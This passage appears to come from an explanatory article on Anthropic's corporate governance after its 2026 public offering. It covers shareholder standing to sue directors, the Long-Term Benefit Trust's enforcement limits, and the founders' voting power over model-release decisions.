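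Directors of an ordinary company have some of this freedom too. They could hold back a model because a disaster would hurt the business in the long run, and courts would usually accept that. Being a public benefit corporation matters more when directors have no such business argument. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public as well as the price.

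Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a private company, only the 2% test applies, which would have meant a stake of about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Going public therefore allowed thousands more investors to bring such a case, including any who think Anthropic is too reckless. People who don't own shares can sue the company if its product injures them, but they can't ask a court to make directors balance these interests.

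Taking the trustees to court is much harder. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them for a year, and keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, 10% of all shares would cost about $150 billion. The real figure is lower because Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes, but it is still far more than most investors could afford. Someone who first bought shares in November 2026 also couldn't sue before November 2027. The trustees themselves, the company and the founders' voting company can enforce the agreement without meeting these requirements.

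If four trustees ignored evidence that a model was dangerous, the fifth could go to court. A member of the public couldn't, and an ordinary shareholder could sue only the directors.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared before most of the documents were public. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't said how many of them it would take. Until the company published the details, outsiders had no reason to believe the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though Anthropic still got credit for having it.

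Secrecy remained a problem until just before the offering. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque but said it could block important decisions. loops suspected that a separate voting agreement, also private, might require the trustees to choose directors in a certain way.

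Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an experiment and the override as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or extreme, and without an override nobody could correct them.

Both sides have to revise their arguments in light of the 2026 documents. The sceptics were right that others can overrule the trustees, and the rule on the designated director gives management and staff another way to do so. But large investors now seem less of a threat, because Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. The seven founders are the people most able to overrule the trustees, and they say they created the Trust to protect the mission.

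That may reassure anyone who trusts the founders, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a check on them. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Stokel-Walker adds that the founders helped pick the first ones. Their influence over the selection should fade as trustees choose their own successors.

The trustees still have some power over releases. If the Trust had filled its empty seat, four determined directors elected by the trustees could stop a launch immediately, even if the founders objected. Overruling them would take an employee vote or a very large majority of shareholders. Either would be public and slow enough to embarrass a company that markets itself on safety, so a chief executive might well prefer to delay the launch by a month.

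The trustees' position should also improve as the founders leave. Once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, its 50.1% vote ends. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for new shareholders to take over quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. But the founders could stay for decades, and the company expects to make its most dangerous release decisions much sooner.
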